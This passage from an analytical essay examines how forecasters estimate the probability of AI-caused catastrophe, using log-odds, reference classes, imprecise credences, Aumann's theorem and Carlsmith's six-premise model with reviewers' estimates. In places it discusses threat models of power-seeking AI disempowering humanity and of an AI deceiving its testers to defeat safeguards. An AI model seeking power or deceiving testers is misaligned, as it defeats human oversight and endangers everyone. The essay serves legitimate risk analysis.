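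Someone might also think it 90% likely that alignment is impossible in the time available. No amount of research could raise her estimate of the chance of survival above 10%, so each further unit of research would eventually add almost no bits. The commenter claimed only that the result holds if the uncertainty is logistic, and nobody in the discussion gave evidence that it is.

### What one bit is worth

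Even people who agree on the bits can disagree about whether the work is worth doing. Halving the odds of catastrophe has very different effects on its probability, depending on where one starts:

| Probability of catastrophe | After a one-bit reduction | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.50% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 |
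| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.10 |

The reduction in risk is largest, at 17.2 percentage points, for someone who starts at about 59%. It is very small for someone who starts near 0% or 100%, so a convinced optimist and a convinced pessimist can both conclude that a successful project isn't worth much, the optimist because the risk was already low and the pessimist because it remains high.

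Suppose three funders would each pay up to $1 billion for every percentage point of risk removed, and all agree that a research programme would lower the log-odds of doom by one bit. The funder whose P(doom) is 20% would pay up to $8.9 billion for it, the funder at 99% just under $1 billion, and the funder at 0.1% only $50 million. If the programme costs $2 billion, only the first would fund it. Since they agree on what the research would achieve, they disagree about funding it only because their estimates of P(doom) differ.

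Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because the curve was steeper there, and that he was now trying a little less hard. Someone who valued each bit equally would have had no reason to slow down.

### Why not simply maximize the chance of survival?

Maximizing log-odds and maximizing probability lead to the same choice between two improvements whose results are certain, because whatever raises one raises the other. The two goals can favor different actions when the results are uncertain. A critic in the comments compared a plan that leaves humanity with a 0.5% chance of survival to a gamble that leaves it with either 0.1% or 1%, each equally likely. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds of survival are −8.3 bits, against −7.6 for the first plan, so anyone maximizing average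 log-odds would choose the first plan despite its lower chance of survival.

Such a person could also have a reason to avoid learning things. Before the gamble is settled, her chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.5 bits. If she finds out which of the two chances she really has, she will be at −8.3 bits on average. She loses 0.8 bits by learning something that changes nobody's chance of survival, and might pay not to be told. (When survival is more likely than not, the bias runs the other way and makes gambles look better than they are.)

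Yudkowsky replied that in the long run one should maximize the probability of survival itself. Maximizing gains in log-odds was a short-term rule for people whose probability of survival was still very low, and he compared it to betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet shouldn't stake all her money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because she has a 49% chance of losing everything and being unable to bet again. She should risk only part of her money each time. Similarly, someone who expects many later opportunities to double a small chance of survival should protect that chance.

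The critic wasn't fully convinced, arguing that if Yudkowsky expected a long run of such gains, he should already be more hopeful, because a current credence should include any expected improvement. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his post by saying that he expected a few projects to add bits and bad news to take them away. But then the rule depends on gains that he doesn't expect to add up to much.

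Another commenter pointed out that people measure wealth in dollars without thinking every dollar equally valuable. Bits could likewise measure how much a project achieves, while the decision to fund it depends on the probability of survival. This answers the critic's examples, but it means dignity is no longer a goal in its own right.

A further objection concerns people who might be wrong about how bad things are. Suppose a pessimist thinks it 95% likely that humanity's chance of survival is 0.1%, and 5% likely that the problem is much easier and the chance is 50%. A project that adds one bit in either case raises her overall chance of survival by about 0.9 percentage points, and about 90% of that comes from the easier case. To do the most good, she should choose work that helps in the easier case, even though she thinks that case is unlikely. This is uncomfortably close to the wishful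 thinking that Yudkowsky warned about, except that she keeps the 5% in her calculation, while his wishful thinkers forget that they have assumed anything.

Ladish wanted to plan for unlikely ways of winning too, and took his slogan from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is losing badly can "play to her outs" by working out which cards could still save the game and playing as if she will draw one of them. Ladish accepted the goal of maximizing log-odds and thought his strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's, but he worried that the phrase "dying with dignity" was bad for morale. It made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting, and he said that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation after hearing so often that every plan would fail.

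Several people who commented on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* thought the comparison to a card game was misleading. A *Magic* player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. Someone who acts on the few she can think of may ruin others she never noticed, and a drastic plan can look reasonable to anyone who wrongly believes it is the last one left. Ladish admitted that he didn't currently know of any outs, and said the first job was to look for them.

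One participant defended Yudkowsky's wording on practical grounds. Even when two plans both seem to leave the chance of survival at 0%, a person may sense that one is more dignified, and that sense could be a better guide than trying to estimate the chances directly. Others doubted that the logarithms added anything. One had never seen an argument about humanity's chances rigorous enough for the arithmetic to be useful.

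## Why admitting deep uncertainty does not fix a number

Neither side of the 2023 exchange about 20% and 70% claimed to be sure. The pessimist thought catastrophe more likely than safety, but he felt uncertain and humble enough to keep his estimate below 90%, and he could imagine a few unlikely ways for things to turn out well. He then imagined someone about as humble as he was, who expected things to go well but kept her estimate of catastrophe at 10% or more for the same reason. Her view still baffled him, and he could explain it only if she didn't know how soon superintelligence might arrive or hadn't thought much about alignment.

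The optimist answered that people don't usually get to 20% that way. He too would expect catastrophe if people made only small efforts to avoid it, but he expected substantial efforts. He also gave some weight to each of several good things that might happen or turn out to be true. Together, these brought him to 20–30%. He listed four of the good things, and the pessimist replied with his own weights.

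| What might go well | The pessimist's reply |
|---|---|
| Researchers find a fairly short description of something like "harmony and kindness" that works as a target for alignment | 20% likely, but not enough by itself; about a third of his hope |
| Enough of morality is convergent, meaning that very different minds would arrive at it | Perhaps 5%; it sounded like wishful thinking, though he hadn't thought about it enough |
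| AI progress helps people coordinate, possibly after a costly warning | 20% likely; about two-thirds of his hope |
| People use AI to scale up alignment research massively, which solves some of the more obvious problems | He asked what this meant |

The pessimist's figures are consistent. If he put the chance of safety at 30%, and a third of that (10 percentage points) came from finding a good alignment target, he must have thought that such a target, once found, would save humanity about half the time. The other 20 points came from coordination, by which he meant people holding off on the dangerous kinds of AI for several years.

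The optimist gave no separate weights, but he didn't need high ones. Suppose any of the four would be enough for safety, and that they are independent. If each has a chance of 8.5%, at least one of them happens 30% of the time, which is the pessimist's figure. If each has a chance of 29%, at least one happens about 75% of the time. Both people could therefore think every item on the list unlikely and still disagree about whether humanity will probably survive. (In reality the four are connected, since a frightening accident could help both coordination and research.)

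### What humility does to log-odds

One way to model humility is to suppose that a forecaster keeps only a fraction k of the log-odds that her arguments seem to support:

- new log-odds = k × old log-odds, with k between 0 and 1

Admitting deep uncertainty moves a forecaster's log-odds towards 0 bits, or 50%, but doesn't change their sign, so a forecaster who thought catastrophe more likely than not still thinks so.

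| | Pessimist | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99% (+6.6 bits) | 1% (−6.6 bits) | 13.3 bits |
| Each keeps 30% of the log-odds | 80% (+2.0 bits) | 20% (−2.0 bits) | 4.0 bits |
| Each keeps 7.5% of the log-odds | 59% (+0.5 bits) | 41% (−0.5 bits) | 1.0 bit |

Even if both forecasters discard 70% of what they thought their arguments had shown, they are still four bits apart, which is more than the distance between probabilities of 20% and 70%. To come within one bit of each other, they would each have to discard over 92%.

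They would agree exactly only if k were zero, and even then only because both shrink towards 50%. A forecaster could instead shrink towards the number she held before she heard any arguments about AI. If s is that starting point in bits, then:

- new log-odds = s + k × (old log-odds − s)

Suppose two people agree that the arguments, taken at face value, support a probability of 90%, but each trusts them only enough to move 30% of the way from their starting estimate to 90% in log-odds. The one who starts at 50% ends at 66%, and the one who starts at 0.1% ends at 1.5%. Their final estimates are seven bits apart in log-odds, even though they are equally humble about the same arguments.

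Many people start with a low probability and feel that someone has to argue them up. Some distrust abstract arguments and want direct observations before they accept a dramatic conclusion, so being humble about arguments keeps their estimate near zero. Yudkowsky described a similar ambiguity in the word "conservative" in 2001. A conservative revenue forecast for a toll bridge assumes that half as many cars as expected will use it, while a conservative engineering plan assumes that ten times as many will, most of them fifteen-ton trucks.

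### Cowen, Alexander and the low number

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks deep uncertainty is a reason to worry less about the danger from AI. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) observes that nobody at the beginning of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also suspects that people who think about AI for a long time become too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a complicated future would work.

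In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that Cowen goes from saying nobody can predict the outcome to saying it will be fine, without giving a reason. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would be reassured by not knowing what was about to happen.

Alexander tries three ways to strengthen Cowen's argument. The first is that people should assume anything unproven has no chance of happening. He compares this to the early weeks of Covid, when doctors said there was "no evidence" that the virus spread between people, because nobody had yet studied the question. The second is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. The third is that things that could kill everyone have a low base rate, so a forecaster without strong evidence should give a probability close to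 zero.

Cowen's agnosticism limits the probability of any one detailed story about AI, but not the total probability of all the stories that end badly. If there are a hundred equally likely scenarios, each has a probability of 1% and is "pretty unlikely" in Cowen's sense. But if everyone dies in forty of them, the probability of extinction is 40%.

His case for going ahead is harder to dismiss. He argues that the long period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending anyway, so slowing AI down wouldn't make us safer, and that delay could let China take the lead. Someone who shares Alexander's estimate of 33% could accept all of this, because it is an argument about what to do and gives no reason to think the risk is small.

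A very low probability is also a confident forecast. Slate Star Codex, Alexander's earlier blog, describes an online calculator that offered probabilities of dangerous superintelligence from 90% down to 0.01%, and says people complained that they couldn't choose one in a million or one in a billion. In log-odds, one in a million is as far from 50% as 99.9999% is. Anyone who gives a probability that low needs very strong evidence or a very low starting probability, and can't defend it by saying that nobody knows.

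### Indifferent between which possibilities?

Alexander thinks total uncertainty does fix a number. If you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", he writes, you should give it 50%, and anyone with a different estimate has to present a specific case. (His own 33% is one bit below that, and he says it comes from having thought about the question a lot.)

This is an application of the principle of indifference, which assigns each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n when there is no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921 and showed that it can give inconsistent probabilities. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book might give 50% to its being red, since it is either red or not. By the same reasoning she would give 50% to black and 50% to blue, for a total of 150%.

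She can avoid the contradiction by choosing one list of possibilities and sticking to it, but then the answer depends on the list. Here are four lists that someone with no views about AI could write down:

| Possibilities, all equally likely | Probability of existential catastrophe | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 50% | 0 |
| Extinction; survival with permanent loss of control; survival in control | 67% | +1.0 |
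| No superintelligence this century; superintelligence that goes well; superintelligence that causes catastrophe | 33% | −1.0 |
| A hundred scenarios, one of them catastrophic | 1% | −6.6 |

Alexander makes fun of the last list. The aliens on the starship might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion, and anyone who invented enough such stories could bring the estimated probability of danger below 0.5%. He points out that the stories differ in how specific and how likely they are. The possibilities on the shorter lists differ in the same way. Even when the only options are catastrophe and no catastrophe, we need some reason to treat them as equally likely.

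The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose alignment will take between 1 and 100 years of research, a forecaster has no idea how many, and researchers have ten years left. If she treats every year as equally likely, she gives them a 9% chance of finishing in time. If she treats equal ratios as equally likely, so that the range from 1 to 10 years is as likely as the range from 10 to 100, she gives them a 50% chance. The two answers are 3.3 bits apart in log-odds, and her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer either one.

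Forecasters often try to avoid this by looking for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. Alexander offers two for AI. Out of perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none has killed everyone. He also counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one on the human line, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s occurrences in n cases. That is about 1% for the inventions and 93% for the species, a difference of more than ten bits. The second class is weaker, since some early human species lived alongside their successors for a long time, but a forecaster would still have to argue that inventions are the better comparison.

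A more careful search also left a wide range. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined and interpreted reference classes in different ways and got starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for human extinction caused by AI by 2070, a spread of 11 bits. Most of his classes didn't support a probability of doom above 50%. *AI Might Kill Everyone* puts the probability of doom at a few percent, but a commenter on it started much lower. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per decade, and the commenter's own guess for the next ten years was about 1 in 10 million. But mammals have never faced superintelligence, so the average lifespan of their species is weak evidence about what would happen if somebody built it.

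### Two narrow targets

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks that building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques would most likely kill everyone. He repeated this view in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* in September 2026. A familiar argument for it is that an AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and that people would survive under very few of them.

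Others think extinction is the narrow target. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critical review of the book, puts the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. In an exchange under *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to that review, the reviewer argued that even if people build misaligned agents and get no warning shots, everyone dying is far from guaranteed, because every remaining safeguard would have to fail too.

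Both sides can be right that their target is small, since one counts the possible AI goals that are good for people and the other counts the possible sequences of events that end in human extinction. But we can't infer much about how likely a target is to be hit from its size alone. A good darts player often hits the bullseye, though it takes up a small part of the board. Developers aim for systems that do what people want, so the share of possible goals that are safe is weak evidence about the risk until we know how well they aim. Extinction may also be more likely than the small share of sequences suggests. An AI with almost any ambitious goal could use more energy and materials, so very different goals might all lead to extinction, and an AI that could deceive its testers might defeat several safeguards at once.

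Forecasters who disagree about existential risk from AI need evidence about how training shapes an AI's goals and whether safeguards fail together, because counting possibilities can't settle their disagreement. Both are questions about how difficult alignment is.

### Can anyone justify a number?

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, take the more radical position that no forecaster can justify any of these numbers well enough for a government to act on it. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events, and largely agree with Alexander's defence of the practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Alexander points out that if somebody calls a Mars landing "unlikely", a space agency can't tell whether the chance is 5% or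 25%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think there is nothing to base a probability of AI extinction on.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the three ways in which a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The inductive way is to use past cases, as a car insurer does. Insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% depending on which drivers they compare someone with, and they can tolerate that. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

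The deductive way is to calculate the probability from a model that both sides trust. This works for asteroids. Astronomers can work out how often much larger impacts should happen from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or of how people will govern AI.

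The remaining way is subjective. A forecaster offers her judgement and asks people to trust it because of her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, and that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that the more accurate forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under logarithmic scoring, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the Brier score, which penalizes squared error, it would take around a trillion.

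These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck can outweigh a tiny difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough under either score, or about a thousand if all of them concerned events with true probabilities under 1%. Around five of those thousand events would happen, while someone who always says 1% should expect ten. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Their other objection still applies, because good forecasts of a thousand ordinary rare events wouldn't show that someone can forecast extinction by AI.

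*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to observe some of the smaller losses, which could help them estimate the larger risks. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Their record on small disasters will be informative about extinction only if both have similar causes, and a superintelligence takeover might have no smaller version.

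Narayanan and Kapoor also think the existing numbers are probably too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in the AI safety community a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. They set aside the reasons the forecasts might be too low because they say those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That principle concerns what governments may do, and someone can accept it without thinking the risk is any smaller.

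Even they find it hard to avoid using a scale. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label. By that standard, the highest P(doom) a techno-optimist could have would be about 0.015%, or −12.7 bits in log-odds.

They republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a preface saying that the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous. They want policymakers to understand that these forecasts, unlike most they see, don't come from a validated method, and the evidence supports them on that point. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

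*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* advises governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and not to restrict AI development, arguing that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why governments shouldn't make sure that their policies help if the risk is high.

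### Giving a range

A forecaster who finds any single number too precise can give a range. Philosophers call this an imprecise credence and usually represent it as a set of probabilities, all of which the person considers acceptable. The ends of the range can also be read as betting prices. Someone whose range for an event is 1% to 50% would pay up to one cent for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and would sell it for 50 cents or more. Between those prices, she need not do either.

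A range describes many people's state of mind better than a single number does. Narayanan and Kapoor note that forecasters' real beliefs about AI tend to be wide ranges, while the usual scoring rules assume a single value to report. Some people may not even have a range until someone asks them.

New evidence does little to narrow a range of probabilities, for the same reason that it doesn't close the gap between two people who agree on every Bayes factor. If someone's range is 1% to 50% and she applies 5 bits of evidence for catastrophe throughout it, the range becomes 24% to 97%, which is still 6.6 bits wide in log-odds. If her range covered everything between 0% and 100%, no amount of such evidence would narrow it.

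A range from 1% to 50% can also leave her without a decision. If a precaution costs 10% of what a catastrophe would destroy, it is worth taking at 50% but not at 1%. If she plans for the worst number in her range, she acts like someone who believes 50%. Another person with the same range might take the precaution only if it is worthwhile at every number in the range, and so act like someone who believes 1%. They have admitted the same uncertainty, but they disagree as much as before about what to do.

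The philosopher Adam Elga raised another problem in 2010. Suppose someone is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet a person whose range is 10% to 80% seems free to refuse the first because the event may be likely, and the second because it may be unlikely. Defenders of ranges answer that she should plan for both bets together, which is reasonable when she knows that the second is coming.

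Ranges are useful for showing how firmly someone holds a view, but forecasters still have to decide where to put the ends. One honest forecaster may choose 0.01% to 1% while another chooses 10% to 90%.

### A newcomer's attempt

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until then he had worried more about climate change, and had avoided reading about AI risk partly because he feared what it might oblige him to do. He mentions that a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

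He thinks of the debate as a series of layers. The first is the arguments that occur to people straight away, the second is the standard answers to them, the third is the answers to those answers, and so on. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never came out. His main argument was that an AI would have to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now thinks he offered little more than first-layer arguments.

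A newcomer who knows there are further layers of argument can take them into account before reading them. Suppose a first-layer argument has put her at 5%. She thinks there is a 50% chance the standard answer to it is good, which would move her to 30%. Otherwise she would stay at 5%. Her credence should already be 17.5%, the average of the two. If she stayed at 5% until she read the answer, she would be using a number she expects to raise.

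In this case, humility moves her number in a definite direction only because she has guessed how good the unread answer is. The third layer may bring her number back down, and someone equally new to the subject may expect the standard answers to be weak.

Gowers gets more definite guidance on what to do by calculating that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. If he means 0.1 percentage points, the figure is the same whether the initial risk is 5% or 50%. The uncertainty is then about whether mathematicians could achieve such a reduction, which may depend on how hard alignment is.

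### Why don't they simply agree?

A newcomer can also consult people who have thought about AI for longer. Hinton lowered his own estimate from above 50% to 10–20% because of other people's opinions. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem about two people who start with the same prior probabilities, learn different things, and update by Bayes' rule. If their resulting credences in an event are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the credences, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

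To prove this, let P be the shared prior, A the event, and C everything that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person might have privately learned any of many things compatible with C. In each case her credence in A is the same number, q₁, because otherwise q₁ wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over the cases gives P(A | C) = q₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives P(A | C) = q₂. Since both use the same P, q₁ and q₂ are equal.

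In practice, people would reach this point by telling each other their numbers. If two people both started at 43%, and independent private evidence moved one to 70% and the other to 20%, they could return to 43% without saying what the evidence was. If each knows where the other started, each can work out from the other's number how strong the other's evidence was.

If the same two people had simply started at 70% and 20%, hearing each other's numbers would give them no new evidence. A shared prior is the condition that most clearly fails for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the priors people bring to the field, because there is so little evidence that could change them. Freitas Groff's reference classes show how far apart reasonable starting points can be. Some philosophers think that fully rational people with the same information would have the same credences,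 but they haven't agreed on a method for finding the right prior, and the principle of indifference doesn't supply one.

People's credences about AI aren't common knowledge either. Their numbers often concern different outcomes or deadlines, and Aumann's theorem applies only if both people are talking about the same event. Listeners also doubt that speakers mean what they say, and if they can't tell whether a number is exaggerated or toned down, they can't work out the evidence behind it.

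The theorem also requires people to update without mistakes and to see at once everything that follows from what they know. Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are partly wishful, because what people want influences what they expect. Even without wishful thinking, much of the disagreement about AI is over arguments that both sides have read. Gowers's first-layer arguments were weak because he hadn't yet worked through the answers to them, whereas Aumann's ideal reasoner would have seen those answers immediately.

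The two people in the 2023 exchange still disagreed after telling each other their numbers and some of their reasons. They also differed about what to fear. The optimist expected developers to align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over, and worried more about many AIs interacting and an economy that no longer depended on people. The pessimist put low weight on a workable alignment target because he thought little time was left, and said he would be much more optimistic if he expected longer timelines. A good argument about timelines could therefore change his estimate, at least, although a general appeal to humility had not.

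## Models that multiply steps: timelines and alignment difficulty

A forecaster can separate her timeline from her view of the danger by multiplying two probabilities. If only highly capable AI could cause the catastrophe, then:

- P(catastrophe by a date) = P(such AI exists by then) × P(catastrophe by then, given that it exists)

The first factor, arrival, depends only on the timeline. The second, danger, depends heavily on alignment difficulty, but also on whether developers release unsafe systems and whether people can stop a system that misbehaves.

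### Splitting a gap between two forecasters

Suppose a pessimist puts arrival at 90% and danger at 70%, so her P(doom) is 63%. An optimist puts them at 30% and 10%, which gives 3%. They are 5.8 bits apart. To see how much of the gap comes from timelines, we can replace the pessimist's numbers with the optimist's one at a time:

| Arrival | Danger | P(doom) | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 63% | +0.8 |
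| 30% | 70% | 21% | −1.9 |
| 90% | 10% | 9% | −3.3 |
| 30% | 10% | 3% | −5.0 |

If the pessimist adopts the optimist's timeline first, her forecast falls from 63% to 21%, a drop of 2.7 bits, and adopting his view of the danger then lowers it by another 3.1 bits. If she adopts his view of the danger first, that change accounts for 4.1 bits and the timeline for only 1.7. Neither order is more correct, so there is no unique answer to how much of the disagreement is about timelines. Averaging the two orders attributes 2.2 bits to timelines, but that is only a convention. The order matters even more in percentage points, where timelines account for 42 points if she adopts his timeline first and 6 if she adopts it second.

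The problem comes from the probability of survival, 1 − p. Log-odds are log₂ p − log₂(1 − p). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so log₂ p splits into a part for arrival (1.6 bits here) and a part for danger (2.8 bits), but log₂(1 − p) doesn't split that way. When a catastrophe is unlikely, 1 − p is close to 1, so its logarithm is close to 0 and the problem almost disappears. For example, if the same two people put the danger at 7% and 1%, timelines would account for about 1.6 bits in either order.

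### When timelines matter

Published timelines differ by decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists expected arrival dates for transformative AI, defined as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. The earliest date is 2027, from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and from Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In April 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2032. Two models based on computing power give 2033 and 2040, and a survey of AI researchers gives 2047.

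These dates don't all refer to the same event. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, explain that the 2047 date is for machines that outperform people at every task. When the same survey asked about full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. Rewording a single definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. But Sarma and colleagues also find wide disagreement about timelines and risk among coworkers who share a background and have seen the same evidence, so better definitions would remove only part of the spread.

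How much a difference in timelines matters depends on the deadline. Take two forecasters in 2026 who both put the danger at 30%, one with a median arrival date of 2032 and the other with 2047. If each thinks arrival equally likely in every year until it happens, and any catastrophe follows quickly, they give these answers:

| Deadline | P(doom), median 2032 | P(doom), median 2047 | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
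| 2036 | 21% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2070 | 30% | 23% | 0.5 |
| 2100 | 30% | 27% | 0.2 |

If two forecasters are both nearly sure that the AI will have arrived by 2100, a fifteen-year difference in their timelines barely affects their forecasts for that date. Two people who are several bits apart on a question about 2100 must therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the AI would be, unless one of them doubts that anyone will build it this century.

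Timelines can also affect the danger itself. Growiec and Prettner include short timelines among six reasons why alignment is hard, because they leave researchers little time. Two forecasters might both be certain that highly capable AI will exist by 2070, and agree that the danger is 50% if it arrives before 2035 and 20% if it arrives later. One thinks early arrival is 80% likely, and the other thinks it is 20% likely. Their overall estimates of the danger are therefore 44% and 26%, which are 1.2 bits apart. In the two-factor model they seem to agree about arrival and disagree about danger, although they disagree only about timelines.

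### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind, from Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), multiplies six factors to estimate the probability that people lose control of AI by 2070 with catastrophic results. It considers systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

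Each credence in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Credence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | AI progress may be slower |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Specialized systems might do the work without planning or strategic awareness |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may work well, and tests should expose many problems |
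| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents would probably come first, and people would respond |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | A trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is still very far from disempowerment |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future |

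The probabilities Carlsmith gives his premises multiply to 5.1%, or −4.2 bits. In the two-factor model, he puts arrival at 65% and danger at 7.9%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all the premises. In a May 2022 note, he said his estimate had risen above 10%, but the note gives no new credences for the premises, so it isn't clear which ones he had revised.

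Carlsmith doesn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, even though he was looking at the same evidence throughout. The difference between 1% and 10% is 3.5 bits, slightly more than the difference between 20% and 70%.

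To check whether the result depended on the number of premises, he also rewrote the argument with three, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. As he admits, this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

### Where his reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked several people to review the report, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) collects their comments and estimates. Most of the reviews in the table date from 2021, but Carlsmith added the forecaster Eli Lifland's in 2022 and the philosopher Ben Levinstein's in 2023. The last column converts each overall estimate to log-odds.

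| Reviewer | Arrival | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Major failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for this and the next two together | – | – | Above 77% | +1.7 |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | +0.9 |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | −1.2 |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | −2.9 |
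| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | −3.3 |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | −4.2 |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | −4.8 |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% | −5.6 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | −5.6 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | −7.6 |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | −8.0 |
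| Anonymous 2 | Above 99% | 50% | – | Above 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% | Below −16.6 |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | −22.3 |

From Soares to the philosopher David Thorstad is 24 bits, almost as wide as the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. All of these people were answering one question about one outcome with one deadline, so vague wording can explain much less of their disagreement than it can in a table of famous names. (It may still explain some. Carlsmith warns that two people who disagree about a premise may not have the same thing in mind.)

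Thorstad and Kokotajlo's totals, found by multiplying their probabilities for each stage, differ by a factor of about two million, or 21 bits on a base-2 log scale. Alignment difficulty accounts for 9.6 of those bits and disempowerment for 7.6. Timelines account for less than a tenth of a bit, because the two forecasters give almost the same probability of arrival.

The same method works for the whole group. Ten people, counting Carlsmith, gave a number for every stage. In logarithms their totals are sums, so we can divide the variation between people among the stages. (A stage's share is its covariance with the total, divided by the variance of the total.)

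| Stage | Share of the spread, all ten | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 47% | 25% |
| Major failures | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | Below 1% | 11% |

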